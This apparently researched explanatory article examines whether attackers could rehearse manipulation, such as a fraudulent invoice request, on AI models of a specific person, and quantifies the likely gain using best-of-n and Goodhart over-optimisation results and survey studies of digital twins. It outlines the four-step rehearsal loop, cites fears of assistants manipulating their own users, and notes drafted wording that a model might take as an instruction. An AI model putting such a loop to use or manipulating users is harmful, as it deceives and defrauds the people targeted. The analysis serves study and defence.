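# Personal user models as rehearsal targets for manipulation attacks

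## What a personal user model is and how an attacker could practise on it

A personal user model is an AI system that simulates how one particular person would answer, decide or react. Researchers and companies build such models from chats, posts, interviews or survey answers, usually for ordinary purposes such as standing in for a survey respondent or drafting someone's mail. Someone who wants to influence that person, the target, could also use the model for rehearsal, which means trying out and improving their attempts on the model before contacting the target.

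In a hypothetical case, Helen approves payments at a mid-sized manufacturer. A breach at the firm's mail host exposes six years of her messages, and a thief who wants the firm to pay a false invoice downloads them. He sets up a model to answer as Helen would and tries forty versions of his request on it. When a version invokes the managing director, the reply asks for a phone call. A dull note about a supplier's changed account gets approved most often, so he sends only that one to the real Helen. The other thirty-nine never reach her or the firm's mail filter.

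The thief may still have learned nothing about Helen from his forty trials, because the simulated Helen may differ from the real one in ways that matter for his attack.

### Models, twins and manipulation

Such a user model runs on a language model, a program that continues text. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. Given a question and a description of the person answering, it produces the kind of answer that person might give. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) distinguish personalised agents, which adapt to their user, from personal agents, which replicate the user's voice and reasoning. An attacker rehearsing a manipulation needs the second kind. The two kinds differ more in purpose than in how they work, though. A system that predicts a customer's product ratings to serve that customer better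 is already simulating one small part of how the customer reacts.

Many studies call their models "digital twins", a term from engineering. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object that an engineer's twin has measurable fidelity and receives a continuous stream of data. Language models that mimic people do not meet that standard, and the name encourages people to trust them as copies. An attacker needs much less than a copy. A model that ranks Helen's likely reactions in roughly the right order is enough, even if it cannot imitate her prose style.

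Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion relies on facts and reasons that the person can examine, and the persuader's goal is open. Manipulation bypasses that examination by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often works covertly and hides the influencer's intentions.

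The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, and rehearsing on a user model produces cases that are hard to classify. For example, a message might contain only true statements but arrive on the evening when the model predicts the user will resist least. Some would call that good timing and others would call it exploitation. Rehearsal selects the message that scores best, without testing whether it is honest.

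### Three ways to build the model

The simplest method puts the person's history into the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it answers. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, Park and colleagues did this with two hours of interview transcripts, and Toubia and colleagues with the raw text of a 500-question survey. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) instead uses a written profile that summarises the person's preferences and habits. Either version needs some text about the person and an existing model, but no training. The method is limited by how much text fits in the prompt and, with a profile, by what the summary leaves out.

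Retrieval suits a larger archive. The messages stay in a searchable store, and for each new question a search picks out the most relevant few and adds them to the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues combined prompting and retrieval in a prototype that drew on ten years of one author's personal messages. Retrieval needs the archive and a search index, but again no training. The search is its weak point. If the archive holds nothing relevant, or the search misses the relevant messages, the model can use only its general knowledge of people.

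Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Retraining every weight (the numbers that determine a model's output) for each person would be expensive, so builders usually train a per-user adapter, a small set of extra weights fitted to one person's data. The common technique, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + sBA

Here A has only r rows, B has only r columns, and s is a scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, the correction has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Across a whole model, one private adapter tested in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) had 4.19 million numbers per user. The builder needs examples of what the person said or chose in given situations, access to the model's weights, and a training run for each person.

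That last requirement is weakening. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, trained a second network that turns a user's profile directly into an adapter, with no training for the individual. Sui and colleagues learned a bank of shared components from many users and then fitted just eight numbers to each new one. They had reason to expect this to work because, by their measure, 32 directions learned from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of other users' adapter updates, compared with under 1% for random directions. Much of a "personal" adapter seems to be shared across users, so whoever already has data on many people can model one more with little extra training.

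Their tasks were classification, rating and text generation, which are quite different from predicting whether Helen will pay an invoice. *Aplaud* (2026) is a little closer because it uses small per-user adapters to approximate how individuals answer surveys.

### The rehearsal loop

With a model in hand, the procedure has four steps.

1. The attacker builds a model of the target from whatever data he has.
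2. He presents it with many candidate approaches, which may differ in argument, tone, supposed sender or moment.
3. He scores each simulated reaction by how near it comes to what he wants. He may revise the better candidates and go round again.
4. He contacts the real person with the candidate that scored highest.

The simulated score of a message m is p(m), and the real person's tendency to comply with it is t(m). The attacker wants a message with a high t(m), but the loop does not measure t(m) before the last step, so he picks the message with the highest p(m). His gain therefore depends on how closely p follows t and how much t varies between messages.

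A family case came close to this, though no criminal was involved. Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who travels for work, built a chatbot of herself for her 15-year-old son from screenshots of their text exchanges and documents on her beliefs and household rules. He asked it how to persuade her to let him visit a Chicago coffee house, and it advised him to appeal to the value she places on new experiences. The appeal worked, according to Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026), which retells a Business Insider interview. The boy asked for advice but did not test different appeals against each other, so he skipped the second and third steps. Baldeo might also have agreed anyway, so one success does not show that the chatbot helped. She said that her son had manipulated her with her own reasoning, and that she had not built the chatbot for that.

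The loop also has legitimate uses. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental-health clinic that keeps a model of a patient, Diego. Before changing his treatment, the staff simulate whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate him or deepen his shame. An insurer or a campaign could run the same simulation for its own ends and use it to choose a message that would shame him.

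### What rehearsal changes

Advertisers and fraudsters already choose which messages to send. Demographic targeting picks messages that work on average for a group, such as accountants over fifty, and treats everyone in the group alike. It doesn't require a model of any individual, and it misses whatever sets Helen apart from other accountants.

In a live A/B test, the sender gives some real recipients one version of a message and others another, then keeps the version that works better. But some of the people who receive the worse version will report it or warn their colleagues. The sender also can't run the test properly on one person, because a target who has refused one clumsy request will be warier of the next.

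A persuader who adapts during a real conversation learns about the target from her actual replies, which are the best evidence there is. But the target sees each misjudged sentence and may become suspicious or end the conversation, and the transcript remains for someone to read later.

An attacker who fails in rehearsal loses only a little computing time. The target learns nothing from the attempt, and the bank, the mail filter and the platform have nothing to detect. If he rehearses on a commercial service, however, his trials remain in that company's logs, so to stay completely hidden he has to run the model on his own machines. Rehearsal also gives him worse feedback than a live attempt, because the replies come from a simulation. He can combine the two methods by rehearsing an opening and then adapting live once Helen replies.

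### Who could hold such a model

The provider of an AI assistant is best placed to build a personal user model. It has the user's conversations, control of the weights, and data on many other users from which to learn what people have in common. Commercial assistants now also connect to personal message archives, which include other people's messages. An archive of Helen's mail, for example, also contains what others wrote to her. Wellyanto and colleagues report that the strongest public objection to one such release was that users' conversation partners had never agreed to the connection.

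Employers hold mail, documents and meeting transcripts, and some may build models of their staff to improve productivity. Trend Micro's *Employee Digital Twin Attack Surfaces* divides such a model into layers for knowledge, personality, mindset and trust, and names "decision manipulation" as the main risk of the mindset layer. Trend Micro sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in new attack surfaces, but the division is useful because it separates what an employee knows, which is worth stealing for the information itself, from how she makes decisions, which an attacker needs to copy for rehearsal. A thief might take the raw messages, as in Helen's case, or the finished model, which would let him skip the first step of the loop.

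A stranger has only public information about a person, but that can be enough for a tailored approach. *AI can turn your Instagram posts into scam* (Sood, 2026) reports on research in which AI did much of the detective work behind a convincing e-mail. Writing one e-mail from someone's posts is not rehearsal, though, and holiday pictures reveal little about how their owner handles a payment request. Public information reveals more about how politicians and judges make decisions, because they leave long records of them.

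Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of a person built without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The term includes proxy models, which fill gaps in the individual's data with information about similar people. They list "test persuasion strategies" among the uses of a shadow twin, and argue that influencing someone more effectively is one of the main reasons to build one. Consent at the start does not rule out such uses. Baldeo made her model herself and invited her son to use it.

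### From the "Evil Digital Twin" to rehearsal

In August 2023, Ben Sawyer of the University of Central Florida and Matthew Canham, then head of the firm Beyond Layer Seven, presented another form of this worry in a Black Hat talk, *Me and My Evil Digital Twin*. They described "cognitive levers" through which software could manipulate its users, including social norms, cognitive biases and habit loops. The twin was an assistant that mirrors its owner. In *Another AI Pitfall*, Dark Reading's preview of the talk, Sawyer feared that an attacker might compromise such an assistant without the owner being able to tell. SC Media's *AI 'evil twins' may already be manipulating human nature* (2023) reported a related fear, of assistants that use personal details to nudge people's shopping and voting. In both versions the twin persuades the user itself, rather than serving as a model for an attacker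 to practise on.

The idea of practising on a model of a particular person came from diplomacy. In May 2024, Gerald McMahon suggested in the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* that officials could prepare for a negotiation with avatars of their counterparts, built from speeches, writings, e-mails and phone calls. He thought the technology might be far off. By January 2025 the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to a New York Times story that The Star ran as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The tool's stated purpose is to help analysts understand leaders and predict their behaviour, and does not include trying out approaches on them.

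Sawyer and Canham returned to Black Hat that summer with *Evil Digital Twin, Too*, which presented a model of Chief Justice John Roberts built from public records of his speech and writing. They left a one-year gap in its knowledge so that they could compare its votes on recent cases with his. They also remarked that lawyers could now argue a case against a model of opposing counsel. They predicted that "whaling", fraud aimed at senior people, would become the new phishing, "using victim HDTs" (human digital twins). Rehearsal requires such a model of the victim, but the prediction appeared on a slide and was not supported by an experiment.

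The fullest statement of this idea is Garely's opinion piece in The Spectator, *Has China cloned your congressman?* (2026). Garely started from a congresswoman's unsupported claim that Beijing already runs digital twins of every member of Congress, and argued that somebody will build them whether or not she is right. Diplomats used to study their counterparts, but he wrote that soon "they may rehearse against them." He imagined officials simulating the same meeting many times to learn whether a counterpart yields to flattery or to pressure, and intelligence services testing which threats work before making any.

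Garely conceded that politicians are inconsistent and that their public record shows a carefully manufactured version of them. He replied that polls and focus groups have similar flaws but remain useful, and that a twin need only give its operator a slight advantage in predicting the real person's next move. This reply overlooks the difference between predicting a move and knowing what would change it. Party membership alone predicts most of a legislator's votes, but a lobbyist can learn very little from it about which argument would win that legislator over.

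### What the threat needs

Rehearsal helps an attacker only if the model can predict the target's reactions, including reactions to pressure and deceit, which may hardly appear in an archive of ordinary mail. Early results are modest even for simpler questions. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues in which models of individual people, built from more than 500 survey answers, correlated with those people's own responses at only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

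A model of Helen also helps an attacker only if part of a message's effect is specific to her and large enough to matter. If one version of the request works best on nearly every finance officer, an attacker can find it by testing on other people, and even a perfect model of her would add nothing. Studies of personalised messages conflict on this point. Akbulut and colleagues cite one that found messages tailored to psychological profiles significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects.

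The attacker must also have data about the target. This condition depends more than the others on who he is. An assistant's provider has the data by default, while a stranger may find only a dozen posts. Helen's thief has six years of her mail, but he still does not know whether the model predicts what she will do, or whether she differs from other finance officers in any way that would help him.

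## How much an attacker gains from practising on an imperfect model

Under some simple assumptions, a short formula gives the gain that Helen's thief can expect from sending the message with the highest simulated score.

As before, p is a message's simulated score and t is the real Helen's tendency to comply with it, measured here as the chance, in per cent, that she approves the payment. Suppose that across all the messages he might write, t and p both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that t has standard deviation s, and that the two correlate at r. If z is a message's score, counted in standard deviations above the average score, then the expected true effect of that message is

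average t + r × s × z

The remaining variation in t has nothing to do with the score, so it averages out to zero whichever message he picks. He picks the one with the largest z. Write m(n) for the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. His expected gain over sending a random message is then

gain = r × s × m(n)

The last factor is m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx, where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculated it as 2.25 for 50 draws and 4.86 for a million, so going from fifty trials to a million little more than doubles the attacker's gain. They also warn against the common approximation √(2 log n), which gives 2.80 for 50 draws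 and would overstate the gain by about a quarter.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let s be 2 points on the 100-point scale, and let the thief try 100 messages. With a poor model (r = 0.2), he gains 0.2 × 2 × 2.51, or 1.0 point. With a better one (r = 0.6), he gains 3.0 points. If he keeps the poor model and tries 1,000 messages, he gains only 1.3 points. Improving the model therefore helps him far more than searching longer. Most of the gain from searching comes early, with ten messages giving him about three fifths of what a hundred would.

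These figures are averages over many such attempts. At r = 0.2, the message that scores best on the model out of a hundred has about a 30% chance of working less well on the real Helen than an average message. At r = 0.6, the chance is about 4%.

The formula also assumes that the candidates are independent draws, but the thief's forty versions may not be. If most of them reword the same request, he has in effect tried far fewer than forty, and s will be small because they all work about equally well.

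### What a model of Helen adds to a model of everyone

The comparison so far has been with a random message. This overstates the gain from modelling Helen, because an attacker can learn what works on finance officers in general without any model of her.

Her reactions therefore need to be split into a general part, a message's effect on people like her, and a person-specific part, the effect peculiar to her. If the two parts are independent and have standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.2 points respectively, the total standard deviation is still 2 points, because variances add and 1.6² + 1.2² = 2².

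A perfect model of the crowd captures all of the general part of Helen's reactions and none of the part specific to her. Its scores correlate with her true reactions at 1.6/2 = 0.8, and the best of a hundred messages gains 4.0 points. A perfect model of Helen herself gains 5.0, so personal data adds at most one point here, and a model of Helen with r = 0.6 does worse than the crowd model. If the two parts are swapped, so that the person-specific part is 1.6, the crowd model gains 3.0 points and a perfect personal model adds 2.0. Trials on people would be needed to show which part is larger in practice.

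An attacker can use both models. Suppose he already has the perfect crowd model and adds a personal model that predicts only the person-specific part of Helen's reactions, with a correlation of q. With the best weighting, the combined scores correlate with her reactions at √(0.64 + 0.36q²). The personal model adds less than 0.05 points to the 4.0 he had at q = 0.2, and about 0.3 at q = 0.5. Because this gain grows roughly with the square of q, weak personal knowledge adds almost nothing for an attacker with good general knowledge. It helps an attacker with poor general knowledge more, but he could probably improve that knowledge more easily than he could steal six years of mail.

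### Correlation across messages and correlation across people

The r in the formula is a correlation across messages for one person. It is high if the messages that score well on the simulated Helen are the ones that work on the real Helen. Published studies of digital twins mostly report a correlation across people for one question instead.

To see why the difference matters, write the true reaction of person i to message j as

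t = aᵢ + gⱼ + hᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is how compliant the person is with requests of any kind, gⱼ is how well the message works on people in general, and hᵢⱼ is the person-specific effect. If a researcher holds the message fixed and compares people, gⱼ is the same for everyone and drops out, so the correlation reflects aᵢ and hᵢⱼ. An attacker holds the person fixed and compares messages. For him aᵢ drops out, and gⱼ and hᵢⱼ remain.

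A model can therefore do well on one correlation and fail on the other. If its only information about Helen is that she is more trusting than most of her colleagues, it will place her correctly among them for every message but won't help an attacker choose between messages. A generic model that gives the same answer for everyone has no correlation across people, yet it may rank the forty requests fairly well.

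Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, computed the mean correlation of 0.197 across participants, separately for each outcome. The r in the formula is a correlation across messages sent to one person, so it could be higher or lower than 0.197. They note that Park and colleagues, whose interview-based models scored much higher, computed their correlations across questions within each person. That is closer to what an attacker needs, but people in general answer some survey questions very differently from others, so a model can get a high correlation just by predicting the typical answer to each question. Answering a question is also different from giving in to a request. Measuring r directly would mean showing one person many messages and recording each reaction, but the earlier messages would change the person before the later ones were shown.

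Individual-level accuracy also doesn't show whether models get the order of answers right. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Models that answer 3 and 3 are each off by one point, as are models that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair gets the order right. An attacker can still use a simulated Helen who is too obliging by the same amount for every message, because that error doesn't change how the messages rank.

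### How the search can defeat itself

Even where the formula holds, the winning score overstates the attacker's gain. If p equals t plus independent error in the same units, then at r = 0.2 the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of a hundred is 25 points above the average, but the attacker will actually gain only 1 point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The attacker still does better than with a random message, and a longer search still helps him a little.

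Over-optimisation is worse than disappointment because it can cancel the gain altogether. It happens when the attacker searches so intensively that the winning approach exploits the model's errors rather than the person's traits. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes normally distributed errors, which are rarely very large. If the distribution has heavier tails, very large errors are more common, and the top of the ranking fills with messages whose effect the model has badly overestimated.

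Suppose that in the better model, with r = 0.6 and s = 2, one message in a hundred happens to contain something that makes the simulated Helen agree at once, producing a huge score unrelated to the message's effect on the real Helen. If any of the n candidates is such a message, the attacker will pick it and can expect it to work only as well as an average message. The chance that none of the candidates has this flaw is 0.99ⁿ.

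| Messages tried | Gain with normal errors | Gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The flaw has little effect on a short search but ruins a long one. If the real Helen finds the flawed messages odd or suspicious, the last figure falls below zero, and the attacker would have done better to pick a message at random. Language models that play people seem to have weaknesses like this. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a naive persuader swayed a plainly prompted simulated target but not a more structured one.

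Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They treat the score as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and consider only candidates that score above a threshold. If the error has a heavy enough tail and the true value a lighter one, the expected true value of the candidates that pass falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is then nearly always due to an extreme error. If the error's tail is very light, as with normal errors, the expected true value keeps rising with the threshold, provided true values have no upper limit.

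Which case applies to a personal user model has to be tested, and the nearest evidence comes from reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use their scores to improve chatbots. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. One model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, but were harder to classify on 30,000 strings of random text. This is mildly good news for an attacker who sticks to ordinary messages. But neither model simulated a particular person, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the errors are probably not independent of the true values.

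The usual name for the general problem is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on 90,000 of its judgements. They then chose the best of n answers by a small model's score and checked the choice against the large model. The true score first rose and then fell, following

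true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selection has moved away from random choice, and α and β depend on the small model. Since d grows very slowly with n (it is 1.9 for 100 candidates and about 3.2 for 60,000), the decline takes a lot of searching to reach. Larger small models had a smaller β and held out longer. An attacker who revises his best candidates and goes round again is doing something closer to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues also tested. For a given score on the small model, the true scores were similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

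They go through four ways in which a measure can fail, and each has a counterpart in rehearsal:

- Regressional: the winning message owes part of its score to luck. This is the winner's curse again, and with normal errors it shrinks the gain without ever reversing it.
- Extremal: the search wanders off to messages unlike anything in Helen's archive, where the model has little to go on. Gao and colleagues think this explains most of the decline that they saw.
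- Causal: the model has learned a correlation that does not persuade anyone. Requests that quote an order number may have gone through in Helen's mail because the orders were real, and adding a made-up number to a false invoice does not make her checks come out right.
- Adversarial: whatever writes the messages starts to work on the model itself. An AI system that drafts the candidates might hit on wording that a language model takes as an instruction to agree, and Helen would read it as gibberish. Gao and colleagues did not expect their own models to be capable of anything like this, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that were.

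Heavy tails are not strictly necessary for a reversal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider candidates that are either right or wrong, with normal scores in both groups. Applied to rehearsal, the groups are the messages that would work on Helen and those that would fail. Let the working messages score higher on average by D, but let the failing ones have the more variable scores. In a small sample the higher average decides which message wins. In a large one the wider spread does, and the failing messages catch up at roughly

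n* = exp( D² / 2(σ_fail − σ_work)² )

With D = 1 and σ_work = 1, the crossing is at about 7 messages if σ_fail is 1.5 and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. A hundred trials would therefore be too many in the first case but not in the second, and an attacker would struggle to estimate the spread well enough to tell which case applies.

Helen's thief can't reliably work out when to stop testing new messages on his model. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true value of a best-of-n choice either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, there is one best place to stop, but their method for finding it needs true scores alongside the simulated ones. The thief has no true scores and can't get any without writing to Helen. Yano and colleagues offer a rule that needs only the simulated scores. It fits two bell curves to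 them and assumes that the higher-scoring group is the good one, but an attacker with a flawed model has no good reason to assume that. In practice he would probably do best to test a few dozen plausible messages on the model and stop.

Better data would help the attacker more, though also slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a ceiling on the gain that depends on whichever is scarcer, search or evidence. When evidence is scarcer, the ceiling grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons the model has learned from, so squaring M raises the ceiling by only about 40%. They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and the curve fitted the results closely. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better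 than chance. That threshold may not apply to a modern model of one person, which starts with a great deal of knowledge about people. Six years of Helen's mail may well also record 2,000 payment decisions, though hardly any about false invoices.

### When a small gain is enough

A gain of one percentage point is negligible for a single ordinary fraud, but over 10,000 targets it means 100 more successes. That total overstates the benefit of rehearsing on personal models, because most of the gain in the example above comes from knowing what works in general, which an attacker who contacts 10,000 people can learn from their replies. If he already knows this, a personal model with q = 0.2 brings him four or five extra successes in 10,000, and he needs data on every one of those people to get them. Rehearsal looks more worthwhile for the provider of an AI assistant, which already holds such data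 and can run another simulation at almost no cost.

Practising on a model is more worthwhile when the stakes are high. If the false invoice is for £400,000, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth £4,000 to the thief on average, far more than it costs to simulate a hundred replies. The same applies to an official whose signature alone decides a large contract. With targets like these, an attacker can justify spending months gathering data on one person, and even the small person-specific part of the gain may be worth the effort.

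An attacker can approach some targets only once. The thief can't test messages on Helen, so rehearsal is his only way to search for what is peculiar to her before he writes. He has little to lose by rehearsing if every failed message would do him the same harm. But a single attempt gives him no chance to find out that his model is wrong, and an over-optimised message may be the one that makes her pick up the phone.

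## Models built from surveys and interviews

An attacker's gain depends mainly on how well the model's scores predict the target's real reactions. The closest evidence comes from survey studies in which researchers give a language model some of a person's answers, ask both the model and the person new questions, and compare their responses.

### Interviews and normalised accuracy

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each. They put each transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, the models matched people's answers about 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

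That is not the share of answers the models got right. People who take the same survey again two weeks later change some of their answers, and Park and colleagues divided by that consistency:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the model ÷ consistency of the person

If someone repeats 80% of her answers and her model matches 68% of them, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. Dividing makes sense because it would be unfair to expect a model to predict an answer that the person herself would not give again. But an attacker needs to know what she will do on the day his message arrives, and a wrong prediction hurts him equally whether it comes from her inconsistency or an error in the model.

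A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's own consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and someone gives her usual one nine times in ten. If she is asked twice, her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always gives her usual answer is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 110% (90% / 82%).

Toubia and colleagues later built Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. Digital twins made from it reached 72% accuracy on held-out questions, or 88% when normalised by how consistently people repeated their own answers, which implies that their consistency was about 82%. Peng and colleagues point out that Toubia and colleagues did not test a model given only a person's age, sex and other demographic details.

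They also question whether the tests in both studies were new to the models. Well-known surveys and experiments may appear in a language model's training data, and Park's transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews had already covered the test questions. Such overlap can let a model score well without predicting anything, as a later survey in Baltimore illustrates. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, gave each simulated resident a real resident's answers to 258 questions. Six of the questions the researchers then asked repeated earlier ones word for word, and every simulated resident with a valid earlier answer gave it again.

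### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, avoided much of this problem by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies. They preregistered each study, fixing the outcomes and the basic evaluation in advance. The 164 outcomes ranged from willingness to share a news headline to views on hiring algorithms. In total, 1,784 people took part, many of them in several studies.

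Each digital twin was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with one person's full record in its prompt. The record was about 128,000 characters long and took the person nearly two and a half hours to produce. It included personality tests, reasoning problems, economic choices and reactions to prices. The twin then answered the same new questions as the person.

Accuracy here means one minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. This measure is lenient, as the score for random answers shows.

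| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given the full record beat random answers by 0.119 in accuracy, but a model with no personal data beat them by 0.105. Demographic details added another 0.012, and the hundreds of other answers added 0.002, a difference small enough to be chance. If people were as consistent on these questions as in the original dataset, normalised accuracy would be about 77% for random answers, 90% for the model with no personal data, and 91% for the model with the full record. So a figure like Park's 85% does not by itself show that a model has captured anything about the individual.

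The record helped more with the correlation, which measures how well the twins place people relative to one another on each outcome. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Results varied widely between outcomes. For people's sense of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

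Even a model with no personal data had some correlation, since in some studies different participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version. Some of the 0.197 may therefore also come from general patterns in how wording affects people.

The correlation was lower, however, on outcomes where the questions varied between participants. This makes the twins less useful to an attacker, who rehearses by varying the message. The correlation was also lower on politics and on questions with a socially desirable answer, which the twins tended to give. Whether someone would pay an unchecked invoice is a question of the latter kind. The twins did better on personality, conflict and how people deal with technology.

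### How the twins differed from their originals

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, in which the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from its own human's by 0.252 of the scale, but from the answer of a model with no personal data by only 0.175.

When the twins' answers differed from the base model's, they tended toward stereotypes. They were closest to the answers of models given only demographic details, at a distance of 0.132. In a study of fees and surcharges, liberals supported regulation more than conservatives did, but the twins exaggerated the liberals' support. A thief using this kind of twin of Helen would be rehearsing largely on a typical woman of her age, education and politics.

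The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate habits of religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suspect that the base model's training data represents some of these groups better. On this evidence, a finance officer may be easier to model than a very conservative retiree who left school early.

A fourth distortion was ideological. The twins rated people as fairer and more trustworthy than their human counterparts did, and gave answers less critical of hiring algorithms and online targeting.

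The last distortion, hyper-rationality, causes an attacker the most trouble because it affects how the model responds to influence techniques. The twins had near-perfect knowledge of facts that people got wrong. Unlike the human participants, they also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar, better one more appealing. But when an experiment resembled a famous one, the twins tended to follow the published result. They strongly favoured the default option in a well-known organ donation scenario, while the human participants did not. In a less familiar scenario about green energy, only the human participants favoured the default. Reminders about accuracy made the twins choose more carefully which headlines to share, as earlier research would predict, but had no reliable effect on the human participants.

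An attacker who tests a textbook trick on such a model may thus get the result the textbook describes and learn nothing more than he would have by reading it.

### A second test of the same people

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same dataset with six other models to test whether a twin's answers can be treated as measuring the same thing as a person's. Over 17 tasks, average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about what Toubia and colleagues had reported. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on roughly half the tasks they were within the range that random answers would produce. Correlations across questions within one person were much higher, medium to large, though much of that may come from twins giving the typical answer to each question.

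Zhang and Ma also looked at 16 effects from experiments on biases in judgement. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the effects that the human participants had shown, and the other five models reproduced between 5 and 7. In an anchoring task, people's estimates of the number of African countries shift towards a number they have just seen. Three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, in at least 93% of cases, and the anchor had almost no influence on their answers. In another task, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. For the five models with reported rates, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused.

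These failures occurred on classic tasks, where the mega-study suggests the twins would copy published results. Apparently a model may either reproduce a well-known bias or avoid it through reasoning, depending on the task and the model. Manipulators use anchors, sunk costs and framing, so an attacker would want to know how Helen responds to them.

Zhang and Ma also found that telling the models the date or recent events made little difference to the accuracy of their predictions in a separate dataset that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. Gemma 4's accuracy, for example, stayed between 0.784 and 0.788. This gives little support to the idea that a twin could predict which evening the person it models will be easiest to persuade.

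### Why a bad poll can still be a useful model

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked whether a whole sample of digital twins can replace an opinion poll. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) finds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

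This test measured accuracy about groups, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy about a person. If six of ten finance officers would approve a request, their ten twins could also produce six approvals and yet be wrong about eight of the officers. A constant bias in every twin would make the poll inaccurate but wouldn't change an attacker's ranking of messages. Pew's result therefore doesn't rule out useful rehearsal. The exaggerated group differences are stronger evidence against it, because they resemble the stereotyping in the mega-study and would make a model inaccurate for anyone untypical of their group.

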